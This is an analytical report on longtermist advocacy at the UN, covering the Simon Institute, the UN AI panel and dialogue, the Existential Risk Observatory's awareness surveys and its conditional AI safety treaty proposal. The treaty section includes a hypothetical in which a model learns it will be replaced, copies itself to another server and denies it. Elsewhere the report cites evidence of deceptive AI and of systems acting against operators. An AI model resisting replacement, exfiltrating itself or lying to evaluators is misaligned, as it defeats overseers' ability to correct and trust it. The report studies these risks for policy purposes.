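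The Simon Institute credits this to Toby Ord and to staff of the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, who had personal contacts in the secretary-general's office. It claims no credit itself and had little to gain from crediting others, which makes its account more believable. If the account is accurate, the most successful intervention described here came from Britain and the United States and depended on a few personal contacts.

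The institute counted 17 of the 69 proposals in *Our Common Agenda* as directly relevant to longtermist goals and treated the report as its main opportunity. By early 2022, the secretary-general's office had asked the institute to contribute to the follow-up. The institute planned to brief the secretary-general's advisory board on existential risk, help with research for a new UN report on global risks, and build an alliance of supportive states before the Summit of the Future, which the UN later moved from 2023 to 2024.

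At that summit, on 22 September 2024, states adopted the Pact for the Future and, as an annex, the Declaration on Future Generations. By then Guterres had worked out several of his proposals in more detail. The table compares some of them with what followed.

| Secretary-general's proposal | What followed |
|---|---|
| A declaration on future generations | States adopted one in 2024 |
| A special envoy for future generations | States took note of the proposal |
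| A permanent forum where governments would discuss future generations | States agreed to hold one high-level meeting, in the Assembly session that begins in September 2028 |
| Standing authority for the secretary-general to convene an "emergency platform" in a global crisis | States asked him to consider, in consultation with them, how to strengthen the UN's response to global shocks |
| A report on global risks every five years | The UN published the first in 2025 |

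States accepted the proposals that committed them to the least. The emergency platform would have brought together governments, UN bodies, companies and others when a crisis spread across several countries and sectors, as COVID-19 had. Guterres's plan would have let him convene it without seeking permission each time. States kept the idea of a better response but rejected the automatic authority, which would have let a UN official decide when a crisis was serious enough to require it. This was a loss for managing existential risks, because a fast-moving pandemic might leave governments little time to negotiate who should coordinate the response.

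The Pact kept more of the proposed language on catastrophic risk than of the proposed powers. In its opening paragraphs, states declare that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks", many of them caused by human choices. This declaration carries more weight than anything UNDRR wrote in the Sendai review. Its wording is also close enough to that of *Our Common Agenda* to suggest that the secretary-general's report was one of its sources.

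The phrase is harder to trace further back to any advocacy group. Small island states had for years called climate change an existential threat, because rising seas could make their territory uninhabitable, and UNDRR used the word in the same way in its short report to the General Assembly. The Pact does not define the phrase, so a diplomat from Tuvalu and a philosopher in Oxford could both accept it while having different dangers in mind. This probably made the wording easier to accept, but it also means nobody can hold a government to Bostrom's definition.

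The Simon Institute was one of several hundred contributors that commented on the Pact, alongside governments, UN agencies and other non-governmental groups, so a shared phrase is weak evidence even for the third step of the test. The institute's plan to build an alliance of supportive states would have produced better evidence, such as a dated draft in which a delegation proposed the institute's wording.

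In the Declaration on Future Generations, states promise to use science, data and strategic foresight in long-term planning. This matches the institute's original interest in better decisions, but the promise has no deadline or measure of success. A government could keep it by setting up a small foresight unit, even if no minister read the unit's reports.

The UN Global Risk Report of 2025 shows how much easier it is to work through UN staff. The secretary-general could have his officials write it without a treaty or new powers. They surveyed more than 1,100 people in 136 countries about 28 risks. Such a survey can show which dangers worry people and how well prepared they think international institutions are, but not how likely the dangers are. Answers also tend to follow recent events, which is a particular weakness for risks without precedent.

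The Pact's other annex, the Global Digital Compact, dealt with AI, to which the institute had by then moved most of its work.

### Present disasters and worst cases

For many governments, the main objection to this work is that disasters are already killing their people, and they could reasonably ask why UNDRR should spend staff time on human extinction. The least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states account for 11.6% of the population covered by the UN's disaster reporting but about a quarter of the dead and missing, according to the UN General Assembly document on the Sendai review. In some small island states, the average death rate from disasters is up to 15 times the global average. Early warning systems are a well-understood remedy, yet a third of the world's people lack adequate coverage. Donors spend only about 50 cents of every $100 of development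 aid on preventing and preparing for disasters.

Figures in the same document also support a reply. Disasters that states reported to the UN killed an average of 42,833 people a year between 2015 and 2021, excluding COVID-19. The World Health Organization put deaths from the pandemic at 3.5 million in 2021 alone, about 80 times as many. Officials who plan only for typical years will therefore miss the events that cause most of the deaths, and poor countries suffer from those events too. Better disease surveillance would help against both ordinary outbreaks and the worst imaginable one, so a government need not choose which to prepare for.

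This reply is convincing for pandemics but much less so for AI. COVID-19 shows that rare biological disasters can outweigh common ones, but it provides no information about whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe or how a disaster agency could prevent one.

Stauffer answered in New York that technological dangers mostly start in rich countries, while everyone is exposed to them. On this view, poorer countries have the most reason to want a say, and he tied reducing AI risk to closing the gap in access to technology. The argument is stronger than it first looks because the most obvious measures, such as rules for companies and laboratories, would fall on rich countries and take little from aid budgets. Protecting a small delegation's time is harder, since a diplomat who covers disaster relief, climate and health may have one afternoon for the Sendai Framework, and time spent on advanced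 AI leaves her less time to press for the early warning system her country lacks.

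## The UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI

In 2023 the Simon Institute gave up its broad programme on catastrophic risk to concentrate on AI. *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile on the digital policy website Digital Watch, says the institute did so because it recognized AI as "one of the most consequential technologies of our time". The profile lists no project on disaster risk or biotechnology that began after that year. The founders had planned to train officials in making decisions under uncertainty, but the institute's courses for diplomats now deal with AI.

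In early 2023, the Simon Institute submitted *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* in response to a UN request for comments on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that states were preparing. The institute had just held three workshops on preparing the UN for the future, which pointed to AI as an important subject for the Compact. Its staff read what other organizations had sent in by 31 January 2023 and wrote a submission meant to be "maximally complementary". They chose to fill a gap on foundation models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT. They argued that even the engineers do not know how these models reach their conclusions, and that nobody can predict which abilities a model will gain from more computing power.

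The choice of AI therefore rested partly on the danger and partly on where a small institute could contribute. AI also offered an opening that disaster risk did not, because the UN had no standing scientific body on AI and states would have to design one. Choosing AI meant giving up pandemics, the subject where the argument for preparing for worst cases was strongest.

### Drafting the two bodies

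States adopted the Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on governing it. Both ideas were already in the first draft of April 2024, as CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* shows. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) traces them to an advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023. The Simon Institute had asked for neither in its 2023 submission, where it referred to a UN board of AI experts and proposed adding citizens' assemblies.

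The institute replied to the April draft with seven pages of comments. *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, a summary by an outside reader, lists what the institute thought was missing. The institute wanted the Compact to distinguish advanced AI from narrow systems built for one task, to set "red lines" beyond which a risk is unacceptable, and to acknowledge what poorer countries contribute to the AI supply chain. It also objected that the draft did not specify where and how governments would make decisions about AI. The institute and many others commented on later versions too. The UN received hundreds of contributions to the Compact, including some from China, Microsoft and private individuals.

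The Compact left the details of the panel and the dialogue to a separate resolution, which Costa Rica and Spain steered through the General Assembly in 2025. States narrowed the subject over successive drafts. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the Compact. The third revision, of 24 June, applied them to the resolution, and the fourth, of 17 July, also applied them to everything the panel and the dialogue would do. The final text kept that limit, so neither body may take up the military uses of AI that the Global Challenges Foundation counts among its five catastrophic risks.

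States also narrowed the panel's scientific task. The first draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce (2025) reproduced beside its own comments on behalf of business, had the panel assess the "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI. The adopted resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), leaves out "capabilities" and has the panel synthesize and analyse existing research. The panel can still report on what AI systems can do, but the resolution does not provide for it to test them. Each year the panel must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, and it may add shorter briefs. States adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025 (UN General Assembly record).

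During these negotiations, the Simon Institute published a report on the structure of the two bodies, submitted recommendations, and ran workshops for the negotiators. According to Digital Watch, the institute provided a three-part briefing series for missions in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, live demonstrations of AI systems, and private help for individual officials.

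### What the institute asked for and what states adopted

The table compares the institute's earlier requests with the resolution. The institute wrote those requests for the Compact, which has a much broader scope, so a request missing from the resolution was not necessarily rejected on its merits.

| The institute's request | The resolution of August 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarships in AI for experts from poorer countries (2023) | Makes gaps in capacity a subject for the dialogue and encourages UN bodies to help; no scholarships | Partly adopted |
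| Safety standards that work across borders (2023) | Makes the compatibility of national approaches a subject for the dialogue | Partly adopted |
| A forum to coordinate independent audits of AI (2023) | Nothing | Not adopted |
| Common reporting of AI incidents and rights for whistleblowers (2023) | Only a general aim to share "lessons learned" | Not adopted |
| A distinction between advanced and narrow AI (2024) | Nothing | Not adopted |
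| Red lines for unacceptable risks (2024) | Nothing | Not adopted |
| A decision on where and how governments will decide (2024) | A place for discussion, and talks in 2027 on "common understandings" | Partly adopted |

States adopted none of the seven requests in full. They partly adopted those that gave them something to discuss and left out those that would have put demands on AI companies. The partly adopted requests are also the least distinctive, since many developing countries want help with AI independently of the institute.

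Other groups also argued over the panel's design, and several wanted opposite things. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil-society coalition, asked for strict conflict-of-interest rules and a ban on members with industry backing, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, wanted the panel to be open to experts with "pro-innovation" views. States adopted part of the coalition's request. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date, but people from industry may serve. The resolution requires donors' gifts to the panel to be published, but not these disclosures.

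The panel's size was also in dispute. The National Taxpayers Union warned in *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role* that a large panel might work badly, and suggested temporary working groups. States settled on 40 members, who may set up working groups as needed.

Countries disagreed most sharply over the panel's independence from governments, according to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the compromise, the secretary-general proposes the members, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appoints them. The co-chairs can meet the Assembly up to twice a year to hear its views, but governments do not approve the panel's report.

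The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended timing the panel's annual report to coincide with the dialogue. The resolution links the two, but the first draft, which the Oxford group was building on, already required the panel to present its findings at the dialogue. The group also wanted an advisory council that could add footnotes to the report, but states did not create one.

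The institute was advising on these same questions, so it may have shaped any of the four outcomes. But many others were pressing negotiators at the same time, and the evidence shows only that the institute took part in work on the resolution, which is the first step of the test.

### Forty members and an American objection

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and Guterres announced his list of 40 on 4 February 2026. The Assembly appointed them for three years from 12 February. No country could have more than two members. The United States had two, IISD reported in *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

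The consensus of the previous August did not last, and the Assembly had to vote on the list of experts. The Inquirer reported that an American delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". She feared the influence of authoritarian governments and called the selection "nontransparent". Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the panel but was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. China wanted the panel to treat help for poorer countries as a "core issue".

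The American objection about authority is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which does not allow the panel to prescribe policy and so gives it no authority over AI. Any influence it has will come from governments that choose to believe it. The complaint about transparency is more reasonable, because outsiders cannot check why the reviewers chose these 40 candidates over the other 2,560.

### The preliminary report

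The members chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after their term began, and plan to publish their first full report in 2027. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports. The AI panel's faster pace suits a fast-moving subject, but it leaves much less time for outside scientists to find mistakes.

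According to a United Nations press release (2026), the report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to the economy, human rights and child safety. It warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also says that governments need evidence to act well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. According to figures from the report highlighted by The Next Web (2026), the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%.

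In the press release, Bengio said there was growing evidence that AI systems behave deceptively, and that science cannot guarantee that a more capable system will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Researchers call the first possibility loss of control, meaning that an AI system does damage its operators did not want and cannot stop. Ressa went further and listed risks "to our species".

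These are cautious claims. Nobody can rule out a catastrophe, but that does not show how likely one is, and no one has a figure for AI comparable to the astronomers' odds for the asteroid 2024 YR4. The dilemma about evidence is a good reason to start cheap precautions early but a weaker reason for expensive ones, because people could say the same of almost any new technology they feared.

The report brought before every government a concern that the Simon Institute had raised in its 2023 submission, that AI might escape human control. This is poor evidence that the institute had much influence on the report, because Bengio was already among the best-known scientists warning of that danger.

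### Two days in Geneva

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. They had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, according to a United Nations advisory (2026). More than half came from Asia and Africa. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), another of the seven organizations, argued in its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that few decisions about the direction of AI are open to democratic deliberation between countries.

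The programme's themes were the opportunities of AI, gaps in access to it, safety, and human rights. Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD listed as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The institute had asked for red lines, among other things, in 2024, though the secretary-general can only recommend them. The Stack reported that he also named "killer robots" as his chief concern, although states had limited the meeting to civilian AI.

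Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls the dialogue the first international forum on AI where all 193 member states sat at the same table. But *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a critique by Aneja and Gupta (2026) of the Digital Futures Lab, describes the United States as absent. The Brookings figure is best read as the number of states that could take part, which is still more than at earlier AI summits.

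The Geneva meeting created no obligations. The resolution provides only for a summary, which the co-chairs write on their own responsibility. Governments will first negotiate in May 2027, at the second dialogue in New York, where the co-chairs must seek agreement on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, at which states may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue in their present form. Since the Geneva meeting, the panel has given an account of the July attack on Hugging Face, and researchers at the Institute for Futures Studies have criticized that account.

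### Critics and defenders

Some critics doubt that the panel is independent. The Tech Policy Press article *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* points out that member states appoint the experts and that the panel's reports must follow a political calendar. Defenders can reply that members serve in a personal capacity and that no government edits what they write. This reply addresses concerns about the reports' text better than concerns about who writes them, because a member who wants a second term has a reason not to offend the governments that would have to reappoint her.

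Other critics think the UN is avoiding the companies that build AI. *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (PassBlue, 2026) argues that the UN focuses on the demand for AI and neglects oversight of the supply. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) approves of one sentence in the report that traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, but thinks the rest overlooks the people who make those decisions. Bengio said more bluntly in Geneva that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely set the speed and direction of AI (ITU, *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*).

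Aneja and Gupta make the broadest criticism. They welcome the wide range of countries and civil-society groups that took part, but observe that researchers had already documented many of the harms discussed and that the UN cannot force anyone to act. They want the dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosure by companies and enforceable red lines. States would have to agree to those powers, however, and the United States, which has three-quarters of the computing power, stayed away. Their other proposal is to give national regulators practical tools, such as model rules for buying AI or reporting incidents. This does not need US consent and is more likely to happen.

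An expert named Lewis told CyberScoop that the leading AI powers might ignore a panel that includes countries that build little AI, as a driver ignores passengers "telling you how to drive the bus". Tiffany Saade, who advises the Lebanese government, answered that giving these countries a chance to shape policy was the point. These countries do have an interest in how AI is developed, especially if the danger is a catastrophe, but Lewis is probably right about how the leading powers will react.

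The panel also overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI that grew out of the 2023 AI summit in Britain. Bengio also chairs that report. In a paper written before states adopted the Compact, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed a broad UN report and a separate scientist-led report on the risks of advanced AI. This would have given advanced AI the separate treatment the institute wanted without changing the UN text.

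A co-lead of the dialogue's safety session replied in Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the Geneva meeting could help connect scientific efforts that had mostly been isolated. The UN report also covers a broader subject and reaches governments that had no part in the other report. However, the two reports' agreement about catastrophic risk should not count as independent confirmation, because they share a chair and draw on much of the same research.

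### Neutral facilitator and advocate

The Simon Institute presents itself as a neutral facilitator but also recommends policy, and these roles are hard to combine. Luma's *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, the page for an event in the San Francisco Bay Area, says that diplomats respect the institute for "neutral facilitation" and lists designing the UN panel among the subjects its team works on. The institute's profile on a donation site, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, says that it develops recommendations to "strengthen international oversight". Its co-founder, Stauffer, also co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a paper by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues on reforming the AI summits. His co-authors include Bengio and two employees of Google DeepMind.

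The two roles are compatible if neutrality means not taking sides between states. When developing and richer countries disagreed about government influence on the panel, a facilitator could explain the drawbacks of each option without favoring one, even while believing that advanced AI is dangerous.

But the institute favors some subjects over others in its work with diplomats. It chose AI over pandemics and, within AI, the most advanced systems. Its largest published grant, $1.46 million over two years, appears in Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* under risks from advanced AI. A delegate from a small mission may learn most of what she knows about AI from a few briefings, so she would struggle to notice what they leave out. If they concentrate on loss of control, she may never hear the case for discussing crop forecasts or surveillance instead.

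Publishing its recommendations lets delegates look up the institute's positions before a workshop. The institute could also tell them at the start which options it favours and invite a speaker who disagrees. Its private advice is harder to check, because only the official who receives it can tell whether the institute set out all the options or mainly the one it prefers.

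## The Existential Risk Observatory and its AI treaty proposal

The Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam tries to influence policy by first changing what the public worries about. Otto Barten, a physicist and sustainable energy engineer, founded it in May 2021, with the entrepreneur Joep Sauren as treasurer. In 2014, Barten saw a talk by Anders Sandberg, who later joined the Institute for Futures Studies, and was surprised that nobody around him was debating human extinction, according to Pledge Times' *Is humanity dying out due to AI?*, a translated Dutch press report. He had worked on clean energy but came to think existential risks were "even more important than climate", according to his OECD profile, *Otto Barten*.

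The Existential Risk Observatory argued, in the post that introduced it to effective altruists, that most people had never heard of existential risk and that researchers had little reason to tell them. It expected wider awareness to bring more talent, money and institutes, and to lead governments to give the subject higher priority. The Simon Institute, by contrast, had at first avoided public campaigns. The Observatory had considered the dangers of panic and politicization, but saw little of either in social media users' responses to earlier articles on the subject. That is thin evidence, because a successful campaign might politicize the subject even though a few articles in serious newspapers are unlikely to.

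### Targets and results

The Observatory's first target was to raise the number of articles on existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by 25% by the end of March 2022. It met this target with two articles, in *De Telegraaf* and *Het Parool*. By its own count, Dutch national print media published seven other articles about existential risk and AI in 2021 without its help, so the two were an increase of 29%.

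For 2022, the Observatory set a harder target of at least three articles in leading Dutch media and three in leading American media. A progress report later that year mentioned two more Dutch opinion pieces. The first of its four articles in the American magazine *TIME* came out on 27 February 2023, two months after the target year ended. The others followed in July 2023, May 2024 and November 2024, according to TIME's *Otto Barten* page. By then, Barten counted about 20 other media items over two years, so the group eventually published much more than it first planned.

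The group had also narrowed its focus to AI. In 2021 it tried out social media messages on climate and pandemics as well as AI, and invited a nuclear weapons activist to its first conference. All four *TIME* articles are about AI, and by November 2024 Barten was describing the group's purpose simply as reducing existential risk from AI.

The Observatory had also organized four debates by late 2024, at which scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell met journalists and members of parliament. Some were held shortly before an international AI summit. Barten says these events helped move the summits towards concern about existential risk. The debates show that the group had access to politicians, which is the first step of the four-step test, but Barten cites no summit text that changed as a result.

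In June 2023 Barten and his campaign manager, Ruben Dieleman, helped start a petition asking Dutch politicians to take control of AI development. Several former politicians signed it, including Lodewijk Asscher and Klaas Dijkhoff. Marleen Stikker, who directs the Amsterdam research centre Waag Futurelab, told the Dutch press that she agreed with 80% of it but would not sign because it used the term "existential risk". She thought there was no scientific evidence for extinction by AI, and that talking about it draws attention away from disinformation and discrimination. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports evidence against her second point from three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. However, the experiments measured what individuals worry about, and talk of extinction could still displace other harms in parliament, where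 time is more limited than people's capacity for concern.

Dassen, a Dutch MP, has since made a complaint much like the Observatory's. In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, a policy paper submitted to parliament, he calls the public debate on AI inadequate and sees an "alarming lack of urgency" among his colleagues. Many people were saying this by then, so the similarity is not evidence that the Observatory persuaded him.

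### Do articles change minds?

The Observatory tried to measure whether its method works, which few advocacy groups do. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that recruits survey participants. Barten summarized her study under his first name in *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023).

Georgiadis divided the participants into ten groups of 50 and showed each group one item. Three items were videos: a CNN report featuring Stephen Hawking's warning, a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings, and a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie. The other seven were articles, from outlets such as *Vox*, the *Washington Post* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. She asked people before and after seeing the item to rank the events that could cause human extinction within a century, and to estimate the probability that AI would do so. She counted someone as more aware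 if they ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. Between 26% and 64% of each group became more aware, with an average of 40%. The mean probability estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

A second round in April 2023 tested seven items on 350 Americans. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, an article in *The Economist* raised awareness in 52% of its readers, compared with about 30% for two Fox News items. An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *TIME* raised the mean estimate of the probability of extinction by 11 percentage points. Barten's *TIME* article, written with Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4, one of the two smallest effects.

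The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more, but the study cannot isolate the effect of trust because the items also differed in length, content and speaker. With 50 people per item, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and *The Economist*'s lead over CNN was two people.

The design has more basic problems. No control group read about something else, and people who answer a question, read an alarming article and then get the same question again can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. Every item in the first study was a warning, so the results do not show how long the effect would last if participants then read an equally good article by a sceptic. The sample is also politically skewed. In a comment on the summary, Peter Wildeford noted that 74% of Prolific's American participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

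Neither round included a later follow-up with participants. The Observatory assumes that about half of the effect lasts, based on earlier research on persuasion. In a later comment, its founder put the lasting "conversion rate" at 22% and the number of people converted at about 1.8 million. That implies an audience of roughly 8 million, which he had estimated mostly from circulation figures and admitted might be too high. Survey participants are paid to read the article, whereas many newspaper readers skip it. The 1.8 million figure is therefore an uncertain audience multiplied by an effect measured under much more favourable conditions, and I would not use it even as a rough estimate of the group's influence.

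Later research supports the narrower claim that exposure changes what people say straight afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience was unusual in that its median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restrictions was already 50% before the event. The median rose to 70% afterwards, and estimates rose most among those who had known least about the subject.

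### Awareness in 2026

Since December 2022, the Observatory has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts those who mention AI, robots or computers as aware of the extinction risk from AI. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The Observatory reports that it reached 34% in the latest round, in 2026.

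With samples of about 300, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the last two increases are probably real. The question is demanding because people have to think of AI without a prompt. It also misses anyone who believes the argument but considers three other dangers more likely. When readers raised this in response to the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Barten agreed in principle but doubted that it affected many people, since few have three other extinction scenarios in mind. He calls the method rough and trusts the trend more than any single figure.

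He attributes the latest rise to faster AI progress and to news over the summer about AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. The earlier rise, between the first two surveys, followed the release of ChatGPT. If he is right, events raised awareness far more than opinion pieces did.

It is also doubtful whether awareness leads to action. In November 2024, Barten blamed low awareness for the failure of measures such as SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. But in a survey of 3,008 registered American voters reported in Jain's *NEW POLL* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, so almost everyone who expected extinction ranked something else higher. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk to be the least effective theme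 in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people.

These findings count against the Observatory's original premise. The Observatory's best reply is that people who know about the risk often support strict measures in surveys, including a government-imposed pause. Such support could matter to a government that had already decided to act and wanted to know whether voters would accept it, but it gives politicians much less reason to act in the first place.

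### What the treaty would require

The Observatory's main policy proposal is a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Barten presented in TIME in November 2024. He built on an article in *Science* in which Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others recommended "if-then commitments", promises that take effect if tests find certain dangerous abilities in an AI system. Countries would agree in advance on the conditions for a halt and keep developing AI until a system met them.

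*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops the treaty proposal after reviewing others. The treaty would cover any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power, whether a company, a government or an army develops it. The paper uses computing power because it is measurable and because more of it tends to make models more capable. It doesn't specify a limit. The proposals it reviews set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 to identify models with systemic risk. The limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in three years, and a fixed limit of 10^25 would miss it.

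AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the limit and judge the risk. Their staff would examine a model's inner workings during training, at intervals they had approved. They could also demand a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk stays below a stated level. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and risk-management procedures. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk through loss of control, other malfunction or malicious use, the treaty's member states would have to make sure its development stopped.

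To check compliance, governments would require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one uses. They would also track AI chip sales through customs and financial records, use satellites and energy data to look for undeclared data centres, and inspect sites. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial data the most feasible method and tracking devices inside chips the least feasible.

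To be effective, the treaty would need at least the United States and China to join. The proposed incentives for other countries are a share in the benefits of AI and access to trade. Under one model discussed in the proposal, countries that meet the standards would restrict trade in AI products with those that do not. The proposal does not specify how many ratifications would bring the treaty into force.

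### From a finding to a halt

Suppose the institutes have set the limit at 10^25 operations and an American company starts a training run of 10^26.

1. The company's cloud provider reports the run to the authorities, who see that it is above the limit.
2. The American institute tests the model at the agreed intervals. In the second round, the model learns that the company plans to replace it, copies itself to another server and denies having done so.
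3. The institute asks for a safety case. The company argues that the copying could happen only in an artificial test. The institute is not persuaded and finds the risk of loss of control unacceptable.
4. The US government orders the company to stop, and the cloud provider cuts off its access.
5. Other countries check that the data centre's energy use has fallen, and may ask for an inspection.

The third step is unclear about who bears the burden of proof. One sentence of the proposal requires an institute to be convinced that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the company. The next says that development stops if the institute determines that the model *does* pose one. With today's tests, an institute would often be unable to establish either, so development would stop under the first sentence and continue under the second.

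The scope of the halt is also unclear. The preprint proposes halting only the model that failed. In *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (Otto, 2025), Barten describes a proposal "to pause AI" once its risks become unacceptable, which sounds much broader. Under the narrow version, a Chinese company with a similar model could continue until a Chinese institute reached the same conclusion, so the country with the strictest institute would fall behind. Under the broad version, one institute's finding could stop an entire industry, so every government would have a strong interest in what that institute concluded. The preprint also has no rule for ending a halt.

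### Objections and answers

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the debate to worrying about the safety of jet engines in 1920. Barten answered in *TIME* that a single breakthrough might bring human-level AI within a few months of training, leaving too little time to negotiate anything. A conditional treaty suits this uncertainty fairly well, because sceptics who sign it lose little if the condition is never met, though they would still have to pay for the audits and accept the inspections.

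Cheating is a more serious problem. The London Futurists podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* begins with the dilemma that countries would have strong commercial and military reasons to break the rules and that others might not notice. Scholefield and colleagues rely on the small number of firms that make advanced chips and on using several checks at once. Large data centres are hard to hide, so this could work as long as training requires many of them. Scholefield and colleagues accept that verification will become harder if computing power spreads. They also want the treaty to cover military models, which states would be least willing to let inspectors see.

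Barten argues that most countries have a reason to join anyway, because if one country controlled an AI far more capable than any rival's, people everywhere else would be at its mercy, perhaps permanently. This is a good reason for the Netherlands or Brazil to join, but it is weakest for the country that expects to control such an AI, and that country's signature matters most.

Barten has called the timing of a pause "crucial" but left the decision to others. His group later launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how AI models score on tests of dangerous abilities. He acknowledged there that nobody knows which scores would mean a takeover is possible. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The preprint proposes to address these limits by combining tests with audits and safety cases, and by letting the institutes revise their methods as the research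 improves.

Better methods would not make the institutes independent. Scholefield and colleagues point out that developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own products. A national institute has a milder version of the same conflict, since the government that funds it also wants the country's companies to succeed. Security rules may prevent foreign institutes from examining the most sensitive parts of a model, in which case other countries would have to accept the home institute's result. In early 2025 China had no official institute, but five organizations together did similar work.

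A last objection to the awareness campaign is that telling politicians AI could overpower humanity also tells them how powerful it might make their own country. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*, a report on a conference in Vienna, describes the fear that such warnings can serve as "a perverse advertisement" for the technology. Barten partly agrees. He has written that recognizing AI's power is often the first step towards worrying about it, and that leaders' attention might help a treaty but "may also increase risk through other paths". The Observatory's surveys cannot settle this because they cover ordinary adults' views on extinction, not officials' views on national advantage.

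### After the calls of 2026

In 2026 slowing AI development gained support from AI companies. Anthropic called for a mechanism to slow or pause the most advanced work. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

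Embedded evaluators would do some of the work that the treaty gives to safety institutes, and they could begin before any state ratified it. But a company can withdraw from its own promise, and none of these commitments lets a public body order a halt. Governments have moved less than companies. *Who Can Break the AI Safety Deadlock?* (2026) dismisses the declaration from February's AI summit in India as a "non-binding hymn to cooperation".

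The Observatory's proposal also competes with calls for a stricter treaty. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues for an outright ban, on the grounds that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Under a ban, nobody would have to decide when a particular model has become too dangerous, though somebody would still have to define superintelligence and detect it in time. The Observatory's conditional treaty requires less of governments at the outset, which should make it easier to sign.

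The US government's refusal to cede authority over AI to international bodies is the main obstacle to both. That objection might not rule out Barten's treaty, because each national government would order the halt itself, but it probably would rule out foreign inspections of American data centres.

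## Pour Demain and the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative

Two Swiss groups that began in 2021, the same year as the Existential Risk Observatory, have worked with specialists rather than the general public. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, or CHERI, trained young researchers in Switzerland and now trains them in London under another name. Pour Demain, a think tank in Bern, advises on technology policy.

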